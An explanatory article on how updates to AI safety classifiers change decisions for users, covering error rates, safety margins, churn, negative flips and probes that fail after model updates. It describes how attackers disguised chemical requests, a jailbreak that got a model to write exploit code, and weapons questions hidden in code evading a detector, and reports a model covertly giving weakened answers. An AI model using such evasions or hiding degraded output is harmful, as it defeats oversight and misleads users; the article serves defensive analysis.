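# How updates to AI safety classifiers affect all users at once, and how measurement and staged release limit the risk

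## What safety classifiers do and what counts as changing one

A safety classifier is an automated system that scores what people send to an AI model, and what the model writes back, for a particular kind of harm, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A high enough score triggers an action, such as blocking the reply or handing the request to a weaker model. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use classifiers because training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not always work.

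One classifier usually covers a very large number of users. A change to it reaches all of them at once unless the company limits the release, and nobody can tell from the edit alone whose requests will get a different answer.

The classifier is separate from the model, and developers who build on Anthropic's Claude models can see the difference in the data they receive. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's intervention ends the reply with a machine-readable refusal code. Because the two are separate, a company can replace the classifier without changing the model, but to users the model will still seem to behave differently from one day to the next.

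### The path of a request

If a programmer sends a file of code to Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, and asks for a list of the code's security flaws, classifiers check the request during the exchange.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safety classifier system that ran for a month on the traffic of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier for a final judgment. The probe is a classifier that needs very little compute because it reuses numbers the model already computes while processing text. The stronger classifier reads the reply together with the prompt. Anthropic chose this design after attackers in its tests got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the replies look innocent when read without the prompt.

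Safety classifiers keep scoring while the model writes its reply. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* warns that a refusal can arrive before the first word or partway through an answer, and tells developers to discard any partial text.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built a somewhat different monitor for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out, a fast classifier first separates cybersecurity content from everything else. OpenAI set its threshold, the score above which it flags, so that it picks up at least 90% of cybersecurity content. A slower model that reasons about the text then places it in a written taxonomy: low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action. ("Dual use" means that the same help serves defenders and attackers.)

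What the programmer notices depends on the action that the company has attached to a flag. The two companies use at least these:

- A block. The programmer gets a refusal, which on Anthropic's service usually names a category such as "cyber" or "bio".
- A fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, that model was GPT-5.2. Developers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface have to switch fallback on. Once they have, Anthropic sends later turns of the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so one flag can settle several answers.
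- An interruption. For its model Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's own reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that these may pause a task until the user reviews it, or stop it outright when the model runs through the programming interface.
- A restriction on the account. OpenAI adds up flags for each account over time, and may warn the user, withdraw the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.
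- Human review, which OpenAI reserves for certain high-risk cases among the flagged Codex sessions.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on content outside the category the company wants to catch, and a false negative is a failure to flag content inside it. The table shows how an imaginary classifier handles a million requests. The counts are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and "harmful" means inside the category.

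| | Harmful | Harmless | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 (false positives) | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives) | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate, the share of traffic that is harmful, is 0.1% here. Recall, the share of harmful content that the classifier flags, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, is about 1.1%.

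This classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests, but about eleven of every twelve flags are mistakes because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 8%. An operator can calculate the flag rate from its logs, but estimating recall or the base rate requires someone to judge a sample of the requests that the classifier did not flag.

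On a test set of difficult cases, OpenAI's reasoning monitor had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on user prompts, and 88.8% and 24.1% on the model's replies. OpenAI built the set from borderline cases and from attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so these figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic. The figures do reflect OpenAI's stated choice to favour high recall over precision, which it says will harm some low-risk use.

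Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over its month of Sonnet 4.5 traffic, or 500 per million. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper behind the system, gives the same 0.05% as the refusal rate on production traffic, meaning requests from real users. Both descriptions can be accurate only if there were far fewer correct refusals than mistaken ones, so either harmful requests were very rare that month or one of the descriptions is imprecise.

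The company also decides what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines one as a flag on "out-of-scope" content, and in August 2026 Anthropic still counted virology, toxicology and molecular design as in scope. If a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to a weaker model, it is therefore not a false positive under this definition, even if the decision looks mistaken to the researcher.

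### The safety margin

Some flags that look like mistakes are intentional. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on requests it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to pass. Anthropic calls this band of probably benign requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

One reason for a margin is that intent is hard to read. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from someone who wants to patch the program or from someone who wants to break into it. If a classifier's boundary were exactly at the edge of the harmful region, every small scoring error there would let something dangerous through, whereas with a margin, most small errors let through something harmless.

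The margin also absorbs some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick the safeguards. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock one specific behaviour, which often lies in the margin or in the ambiguous zone next to it. It counts among these a method that Amazon researchers used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that reading, but it supports it with a test in which several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration.

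Safety classifiers also block requests from legitimate users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic defends this choice by saying the alternative was to delay the entire model's release by weeks or months. That seems plausible, though only Anthropic can know how long the delay would have been.

Other false positives are accidental. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns developers that classifiers built to detect help with weapons of mass destruction can also flag Base64 strings (binary data written as text), the identifiers that the version-control program git gives to saved changes, and long instructions with complicated conditions. All of these resemble the disguises that attackers use.

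A company that announces fewer false positives may have trained a better classifier, accepted a smaller safety margin, or redefined the category. Often it has done more than one. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% drop in blocked false positives in cybersecurity for that model, and attributes part of it to a new rule that lets users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. The announcement does not separate the effect of the rule from that of better detection.

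### What counts as a change

People tend to picture a classifier update as a new model. Retraining is one way to change who gets blocked, and there are several others:

- New weights, the numbers that a classifier learns in training. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. By its own account, the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.
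- New training data. The rules stay as they were and the examples differ, for instance because the company adds attacks that got past the last version.
- A rewritten policy text. Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a collection of written rules about what to allow and what to catch. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote that text, took comments from experts, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier, so a single release contained new text, new data and new weights. If a classifier instead consults its policy at each decision, a new text takes effect with no training at all.
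- A moved threshold.
- A different action for the same score. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user. After a day of protest Anthropic said that it would make the safeguard visible, as Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported. Billing counts here as well: Anthropic charges for refusals in some categories even when the model has produced no output, and it may alter the list of categories.
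- A different set of users. A company can extend a classifier to another model, or exempt people from it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers" in three tiers of access, and Anthropic may later narrow or withdraw the exemption.

The policy a classifier enforces can also change during testing. OpenAI says it revised its definitions of high-risk and harmful cyber content around the time outside testers were attacking the Codex monitor, and that the published results refer to an earlier version of the policy. Those results and later ones may therefore be based on different definitions.

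A threshold change looks like the smallest of these edits, since an engineer may only have to alter one number in a settings file. But if a lower threshold raised recall from 90% to 95% on the million requests in the table, and raised the share of harmless requests flagged from 1% to 2%, the classifier would catch 50 more harmful requests and flag 9,990 more harmless ones. That would change 10,040 decisions and add about 200 false positives for each additional harmful request caught.

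Suppose instead that the company keeps the threshold the same and retrains the classifier against one attack technique. The new version flags 500 requests that the old one passed and passes 300 that the old one flagged, so 800 decisions change. If every request comes from a different person, the earlier threshold change affected more than twelve times as many people as the retraining.

These figures are also invented, and the order can easily reverse. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Few threshold edits would match that without letting through a lot of dangerous material. The size of an edit is a poor guide to the size of its effect, so it is a mistake for a company to test new weights carefully but approve changes to settings with little scrutiny.

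### Blast radius

Engineers who run cloud services use "blast radius" to mean how much of a system, and how many of its customers, a single failure can affect. For a classifier, it means how many users, requests and dependent systems a faulty change can affect before somebody stops it. It depends on the share of traffic the change reaches, how long the company takes to stop the fault, and the severity of the action that follows a wrong decision.

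The first two can go into a rough formula:

requests wrongly decided = requests per day × share of traffic reached × days until stopped × error rate of the fault

If a service handles a million requests a day and a faulty change wrongly flags 1% of the requests it reaches, three days on all traffic will produce 30,000 wrongly flagged requests. The company does not know the error rate before release, but it can choose what share of traffic the change reaches and prepare to notice and undo a fault quickly.

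Counting flagged requests does not measure how severely users are affected. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who use its models through the programming interface, describes a wide range of consequences. If a customer has an agreement that OpenAI keeps none of their data, a single flagged request may return an error. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may withdraw access to the model for seven days. When the customer attaches an identifier to each end user, OpenAI can suspend one person's access, and for most customers it does so after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it can suspend the whole organisation, including people who never sent a suspicious request. A seven-day suspension can also continue after the fault that caused it has been fixed.

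Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. The protest that Goldman describes was about what the limits did, since a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way of knowing.

When a faulty update makes a classifier too lenient, the system takes no action on some requests it should have caught, and the severity of each error depends on what the model then provides. The harm may fall on people who have never used the service, so it may not show up in user complaints the way a wrongly blocked request can.

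## How one update changes decisions across all users

The flag rate is the easiest number to watch after an update, since an operator can read it from its logs. But the rate can stay at 0.05% even if the new version flags mostly different requests from the old one, so a steady rate does not show that the update changed little for users.

### The changed-decision set

Write f for the old version of a classifier and g for the new one, where each returns 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. The changed decisions are the requests x on which the two versions disagree:

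D = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

Some of these requests are newly flagged, meaning that they passed under the old version and the new one flags them. The others are newly released: the old version flagged them and the new one lets them through. Each newly flagged request adds one flag to the total and each newly released request takes one away, so:

change in the number of flags = newly flagged − newly released

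number of changed decisions = newly flagged + newly released

An operator who compares flag rates learns the difference between the two groups and never their sum. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day. Both versions flag 50,000 of them, but they have only 30,000 flags in common. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | New version flags | New version passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
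| Old version flags | 30,000 | 20,000 (newly released) | 50,000 |
| Old version passes | 20,000 (newly flagged) | 99,930,000 | 99,950,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 99,950,000 | 100,000,000 |

The update changes 40,000 decisions a day, even though the flag rate stays at exactly 0.05%. Those 40,000 decisions are a tiny share of all traffic, but they are more than half of the 70,000 requests that at least one version flags.

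An operator cannot tell even roughly from the totals alone how many decisions an update changed. Two versions that each flag 50,000 requests may disagree on none or on as many as 100,000, so an unchanged flag rate doesn't show that few decisions changed. The range of possible disagreement is narrower when the flag rate changes a lot. Anthropic's August biology update cut fallbacks by about 85%. If the old version had sent 10,000 requests to the weaker model, the new one would send 1,500. The number of changed decisions would then be between 8,500, if the old version had also flagged all of those 1,500, and 11,500, if it had flagged none of them.

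The flag rate also doesn't show which users are affected. Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 newly flagged requests come from one group, such as people who teach computer security. The group sends a million requests a day. The old version flagged 500 of them, and the new version still flags those 500.

| | Requests per day | Flags before | Flags after | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
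| The group | 1,000,000 | 500 | 15,500 | 0.05% | 1.55% |
| Everyone else | 99,000,000 | 49,500 | 34,500 | 0.05% | 0.035% |
| All users | 100,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

A teacher who sends 50 requests a day used to have one flagged about every 40 days, and now has one flagged on most days. Everyone else gets about 30% fewer flags. If the company surveyed a random sample of users about the update, most of those who had noticed a change would report an improvement. The company could find the problem by breaking down the results by group, but only if someone had thought to count these teachers separately.

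The size of D measures how many decisions changed, not whether the changes were improvements. A newly flagged request is a gain if it was harmful and a new false positive if it was not, while a newly released request is a gain if it was harmless and a new false negative if it was harmful. To find out which changes were gains, someone has to judge only the requests in D. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that a request on which both versions agree adds zero to the difference between their error rates, whatever the right answer was. The operator can count D without any judging, provided both versions run on the same requests.

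If a company only raises a classifier's threshold, the drop in flags equals the number of changed decisions, because the new version flags nothing that the old one passed. *Bielik Guard* (2026), on a Polish-language safety classifier, describes a similar correction. The classifier's first version overreacted to text about crime because its threshold was badly calibrated. The developers fixed the threshold and kept the training data and procedure the same, and the false positive rate on user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63% in the smallest model. Retraining usually changes decisions in both directions, so the change in flags doesn't reliably show how many decisions changed.

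### Why retraining moves distant decisions

A company that retrains a classifier to stop one attack cannot directly limit the change to decisions on that attack, because the same weights score every request from every user.

For example, a toy classifier adds up points for features of a request and flags any request that scores at least 3. An attacker disguises his request as a repair job, with program code, a memory error and a plea to fix it. The company retrains the classifier to catch him, then retrains it again after complaints that it flags harmless requests containing crash logs.

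| Feature | Old points | After the first retraining | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains program code | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mentions a memory error | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Asks for a fix | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Includes a crash log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Asks for a working exploit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The first retraining raises the attacker's request from 2.0 to 3.2 points, as the company wanted. It also raises a student's request with code, a memory error and a crash log from 2.5 to 3.3, although the new training examples included no such request. The second retraining lowers the student's score to 2.8, but it also lets through a request that includes code and a crash log and asks for a working exploit. That request scored 3.0 under the original version and now scores 2.9.

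Real classifiers have far more weights, and most of their features have no names, so nobody can trace an update's effects by hand as in the table. The damage can also reach inputs the classifier never saw in training. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) also counts this as forgetting, because a model that had learned to handle unseen inputs correctly can lose that ability in a later update.

Chance can also change a classifier's decisions. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights and feeds in the examples in random order, and either can change individual predictions when nothing else in the procedure changes. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) also lists data preprocessing and hardware as causes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of the image-recognition network ResNet-152 that differed only in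 their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3% of test images, but they disagreed on 10.4%.

Classifiers that moderate text have the same problem. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) reports that for language models fine-tuned to detect toxic text, the decision on about 30% of samples can change with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. That figure covers a set of training runs, so two particular runs will probably disagree on fewer samples. It is still a large share, given that changing the seed doesn't change the moderation policy.

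Starting from the old version's weights removes some of the randomness but does not prevent all new errors. Yan and colleagues tried it with new training data, and the updated models still got some images wrong that the old ones had got right.

An update is most likely to change decisions on requests close to the old boundary. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves a version of this, showing that two models become less likely to disagree on an input as their confidence in their predictions rises. New training examples near the boundary shift it slightly, which changes the decisions on requests beside it. Where a classifier has a wide safety margin, small shifts will mostly change the answers that legitimate users get.

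Unusual requests are also at risk of getting a different decision after an update. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) notes that retrained networks may differ most on atypical examples with rare features. That would help explain how errors concentrate in one group, since people in the same profession or language community share vocabulary and formats that may be rare in the training data. If an update changes how the classifier treats one such feature, the decisions on all their requests can change together. The evidence for this last step is weaker, but *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* found that decisions that depend on the random seed are unevenly distributed across texts about different demographic groups.

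### Churn, negative flips and compatibility

Research on this problem predates safety classifiers for chatbots. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined churn as the expected percentage of examples on which two successive classifiers give different predictions, which is the size of D as a share of traffic. The paper showed that churn can vary widely for the same change in accuracy. Suppose the old classifier is right 90% of the time and the new one 91%. In the best case, the new classifier keeps every correct answer and fixes errors on 1% of examples, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it fixes all of the old classifier's errors, which are 10% of examples, but makes new errors on another 9%, so churn is 19%.

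To reduce churn, they trained the new classifier partly on the old one's answers. It learned from a blend of the old classifier's prediction and the true label where the old classifier was right, and from a weakened version of the true label where it was wrong. They tried this with three learning methods on three datasets, and churn fell in all nine combinations, generally by about 20% and at most by 46%, with little effect on accuracy. The datasets were small tables with at most 10,000 training examples, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the definition of churn is still in use.

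Churn lumps good changes with bad ones. Yan and colleagues therefore counted negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong:

negative flip rate = cases right before and wrong now ÷ all cases

A positive flip changes a wrong prediction to a correct one. In tasks with more than two possible answers, a prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another, which *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls benign. A classifier that only flags or passes has just one possible wrong answer for each input, so every changed decision is either a positive or a negative flip.

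Yan and colleagues replaced the network ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50, which cut the error rate on the ImageNet image collection from 30.24% to 25.85%. The negative flip rate, the share of all images that the old network got right and the new one got wrong, was 4.89%. By subtraction, the new network corrected the old one's mistakes on about 9.3% of images, so it made roughly one new mistake for every two it fixed. Yan and colleagues then penalised the new model for departing from the old one, with extra weight on images that the old one had got right. In a test with two successive ResNet-18 networks, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

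Neither measure captures how a change harms users. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using paid online workers. The workers decided whether objects on a screen were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They could accept the advice, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or find the correct answer themselves and earn nothing. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

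After 75 of 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. The workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistakes. If it did make new kinds, they had to learn its weaknesses again and did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

The experiment penalizes an error four times as much as it rewards a success, which magnifies the effect of a surprise. Chatbot users, unlike the participants, cannot overrule the classifier, but they do learn what it allows. A developer who has found a wording that reliably passes may have to start over when an update moves the boundary, even if the new boundary is better on average.

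Bansal and colleagues also asked how often ordinary retraining produces a compatible update. They defined a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A compatibility score is the share of cases the old classifier got right that the new one also gets right. A score of 1 means that the update broke none of them. One study trained a classifier on 200 examples and a successor on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The successors performed better in every test, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At a score of 0.40, the successor got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. Classifiers trained on only 200 examples are a weak starting point, and most updates to a deployed classifier would be much less drastic.

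### Regressions in language models and guard models

Many safety classifiers are now language models or use the internal states of one, so evidence from language model updates is relevant. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open-weight models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The table sets some of their results beside those from image recognition, converted to the same measure, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong.

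| Update and test | Gain in accuracy (points) | Old correct answers lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, images | 4.4 | 7.0% | Yan and colleagues |
| Same network, twice the training images | 4.9 | 5.6% | Yan and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, school mathematics | 3.1 | 2.6% | Sheng and Lu |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, multiple-choice knowledge | 8.2 | 27.4% | Sheng and Lu |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, harder mathematics | 23.6 | 20.0% | Sheng and Lu |
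| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, harder mathematics | 1.8 | 55.2% | Sheng and Lu |

The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers an update loses. The Mistral update raised the score by 1.8 points but got wrong 248 of the 449 questions that the old version had answered correctly. Because the test was multiple-choice, a few of those old answers were presumably lucky guesses, and losing them does not mean the model lost knowledge. A user who relied on one of them would still see a regression.

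Sheng and Lu also checked whether the lost answers were the ones the old model had been unsure about. On the multiple-choice knowledge test, they mostly were. A randomly chosen lost answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen kept one in 74% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the update. On the HumanEval programming test, the range was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance. A company that inspects only requests near the old classifier's decision boundary will therefore miss some of the changes.

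The closest parallel to a classifier that uses a written policy is a language model used as a judge. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests models that rate how well a document answers a search query. It finds substantial churn in every model family tested, even when the newer model is better overall. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the regression rate was 4.8% with one set of instructions and 11.5% with another. The same swap can therefore be more than twice as disruptive for one operator as for another because their instructions differ, even if neither operator changed them.

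Published comparisons of guard models, which are language models built to act as safety classifiers, mostly report only average scores. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* presents a model that combines the functions of two predecessors, one for text and one for text with images. In Meta's comparison, the new model roughly matches or exceeds the old ones on four in-house test sets covering English text, multilingual text and prompts with one or several images. On one set, recall rose by 4 points and the false positive rate fell by 3. On another, recall fell by 2 points, so users whose requests resemble that set got a classifier that misses slightly more unsafe content. These figures are net changes and may hide larger changes in both directions.

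*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guardrail in production through six updates, each prompted by a new threat. The score for one category, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, rose from 21.56 to 98.98 by the second update, and scores for the early categories stayed high through the sixth. For each update, the developers started from the same base model and trained it on all the data they had kept, including examples of earlier threats. The results are good evidence that updates need not erase what a guardrail learned earlier. They are weaker evidence about how updates affect individual users, because a category's score can stay at 95 while the errors move from one set of requests to another.

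Other researchers try to correct a classifier without retraining it. *LiSA* (2026) derives rules from the failures that users report and applies a rule broadly only when enough evidence supports it. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), Sandoval and Topcu estimate how likely each decision is to conflict with the operator's policy and overturn only those that are probably wrong. This improved agreement with the policy in every combination of the three classifiers and two datasets they tested, and caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. Both methods aim corrections at the cases that need them, but a rule or an estimate can also give the wrong result on requests that nobody anticipated.

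### Whether a more accurate classifier is better for everyone

A company might reply that users as a whole are better off if the new version makes fewer mistakes. On this view, holding it back to preserve a few old decisions would leave more people with wrong ones.

The first half of the reply is right about the total, but it doesn't hold for every user. In the example of 100 million requests, suppose all 20,000 newly released requests are harmless. Of the 20,000 newly flagged, suppose 5,000 are harmful requests from across the service and the other 15,000 are harmless requests from the security teachers. The new version then makes 5,000 fewer false positives and 5,000 fewer false negatives each day, so no overall accuracy measure would show it as worse. But the teachers' flag rate has still gone up 31-fold, and every additional flag on their requests is a mistake.

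An update is strictly better for everyone only if it has no negative flips. None of the updates in the table above meets that standard, nor does any pair of networks for which Yan and colleagues plotted the negative flip rate. In one of those pairs, replacing the early network AlexNet with the much stronger ResNet-152 still introduced new errors on 3% of images.

Someone who sends thousands of varied requests will gain from a more accurate classifier even if it gets a few of them wrong that the old one got right. In the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, the new model gained 520 correct answers on the knowledge test and lost 274, so a user with a random mix of such questions would get more correct answers overall. This reasoning assumes that errors are spread evenly, so it fails for people whose requests are all similar, such as teachers or elderly patients. Bansal and colleagues give the example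 of a system for predicting hospital readmissions that improves from 95% to 98% accuracy but starts to make errors on elderly patients.

The rates from image recognition and quiz questions should not be applied to safety classifiers. If a classifier flags 0.05% of traffic both before and after an update, churn cannot exceed 0.1%, and a mathematics test cannot show how close to that limit it will come. But an update to a safety classifier can also improve average performance while introducing many new mistakes.

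Companies also have some control over which decisions an update changes. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) studies models that perform almost equally well on a task but disagree on individual cases. A company with several such candidates can choose the one that introduces the fewest errors in decisions the old model got right, or one that avoids such errors for a particular group, with almost no loss of accuracy. It can also train the new model to imitate the old one. *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is equivalent to training with an explicit limit on churn, the extent to which the two models' predictions differ.

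A new version that copies the old one too closely also copies its mistakes. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could usually gain some compatibility while losing very little accuracy, but that gaining the last of it meant losing much more. For a safety classifier, the most important mistakes to avoid copying are the attacks that got through, which are often the reason for the update. An update can also make a classifier less resistant to attack while improving its ordinary accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) counts these losses separately as "robustness negative flips". A company that limits churn therefore has to decide which old decisions to keep, and it can only do that by looking at the requests themselves.

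## How classifiers depend on other parts of the system, and how their errors spread

A classifier's decisions can change even when nobody has edited it, because its input comes from other parts of the system. Its output also goes to other parts, such as the counter that adds up flags on an account. A change to the classifier can therefore alter later decisions, and one wrong flag can cause several further errors.

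### A detector made of several parts

The probe in Anthropic's two-stage system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of activations, the internal numbers of the model it protects. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, it escalated about 5.5% of real traffic to the second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

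final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Both scores are logits, which express probabilities on a scale with no upper or lower limit, so a large score from one part can outweigh a low score from the other. A logit of 0 means 50%, 2 means about 88% and −2 means about 12%.

Suppose the system escalates an exchange when the probe's score is above 0, and blocks it when the final score is at least 1. (The thresholds and scores here are invented.) A toxicology student's question gets 1.2 from the probe and 0.6 from the second classifier. Its final score is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.93, so it passes. The table shows what happens to the question and to two harmful requests after three changes.

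| Request | Probe | Second classifier | Final score at first | Protected model updated | Second classifier rescaled | Escalation threshold raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology student's question | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.93, passes | 1.15, blocked | 1.20, blocked | 0.93, passes |
| Weapons question in coded language | 3.0 | −1.0 | 1.20, blocked | 1.42, blocked | 0.75, passes | 1.20, blocked |
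| Weapons question hidden in program code | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.68, blocked | 1.90, blocked | 3.03, blocked | not escalated, passes |

In the first change, the company updates the protected model, and the new activations happen to raise every probe score by 0.4. That adds 0.22 to each final score, which is enough to block the student.

In the second, engineers retrain the second classifier. The new version ranks all requests in the same order as the old one, but its scores are twice as large. Used alone with a threshold of 0, it would make the same decisions as the old version. But in the weighted sum, its doubled score blocks the student, and its mistaken −1.0 on the coded question becomes −2.0 and lets that question through.

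In the third, the company raises the escalation threshold from 0 to 1 to cut computing costs. The question hidden in code has a probe score of 0.6, so it no longer reaches the classifier that would have caught it.

Anthropic combined the scores from the probe and a separate classifier because, in its tests on attacks, their errors were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. But this benefit depends on the weight given to each score, and Anthropic chose the weights for one particular pair.

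The second classifier also depends on the protected model, although it doesn't use that model's activations. It scores the model's replies, so the text it scores changes when a new model writes longer or more technical answers.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described this kind of dependence in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) give the example of an engineer who changes the default value of one input from 0 to −1 and drastically alters the whole system's behaviour. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes a related problem, the "correction cascade", in which a small improvement to one part makes the system that uses it perform worse. The rescaled classifier could be an example, if its larger scores reflect better-justified confidence. According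 to *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), such cascades can end in a deadlock in which improving a part no longer improves the whole.

### When the model beneath a probe changes

Google also uses probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits a team there with adding them to production versions of Gemini. Several experiments in 2026 tested what happens to an old probe when the underlying model changes.

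In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open-weight models, updated the models in twelve ways and ran the unchanged probes on the new activations. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning caused a drop of that size in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. It left AUC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable, in 13.75% of tests.

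When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Most of the information was still in the updated models, but the old probes' weights no longer matched how the models represented it.

AUC doesn't involve a threshold, so it can stay high while the number of blocked users rises sharply. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) therefore kept both the probe and its threshold constant. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version. Replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by less than 0.006.

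The table shows five of the 18 comparisons. The ratio is an average over 1,000 random divisions of the test prompts, so the first row has 17.4 rather than 15.

| Update | New false positive rate ÷ old | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat | 2.3 | 77.3%, 83.9% | 0.981, 0.981 |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, chat | 1.0 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
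| Tulu 3, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8%, 81.4% | 0.987, 0.987 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The last row is the most worrying for safety. The share of harmful prompts the probe caught fell from about three quarters to about a third. False positives also almost disappeared, so an operator who judged the update by user complaints would think it had gone well.

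In ten of the 18 comparisons the false positive rate at least doubled, but most of those updates turned a base model into a chat model. A company would be unlikely to keep the old probe after such a large change. Eight of the updates started from a model that had already had instruction training. One of these more than doubled the false positive rate, one nearly eliminated false positives, and the other six kept the rate between half and double its previous value. "Changing anything changes everything" therefore overstates the effect of a typical update, but it is a reasonable warning because nobody could have identified the two bad cases from the AUC.

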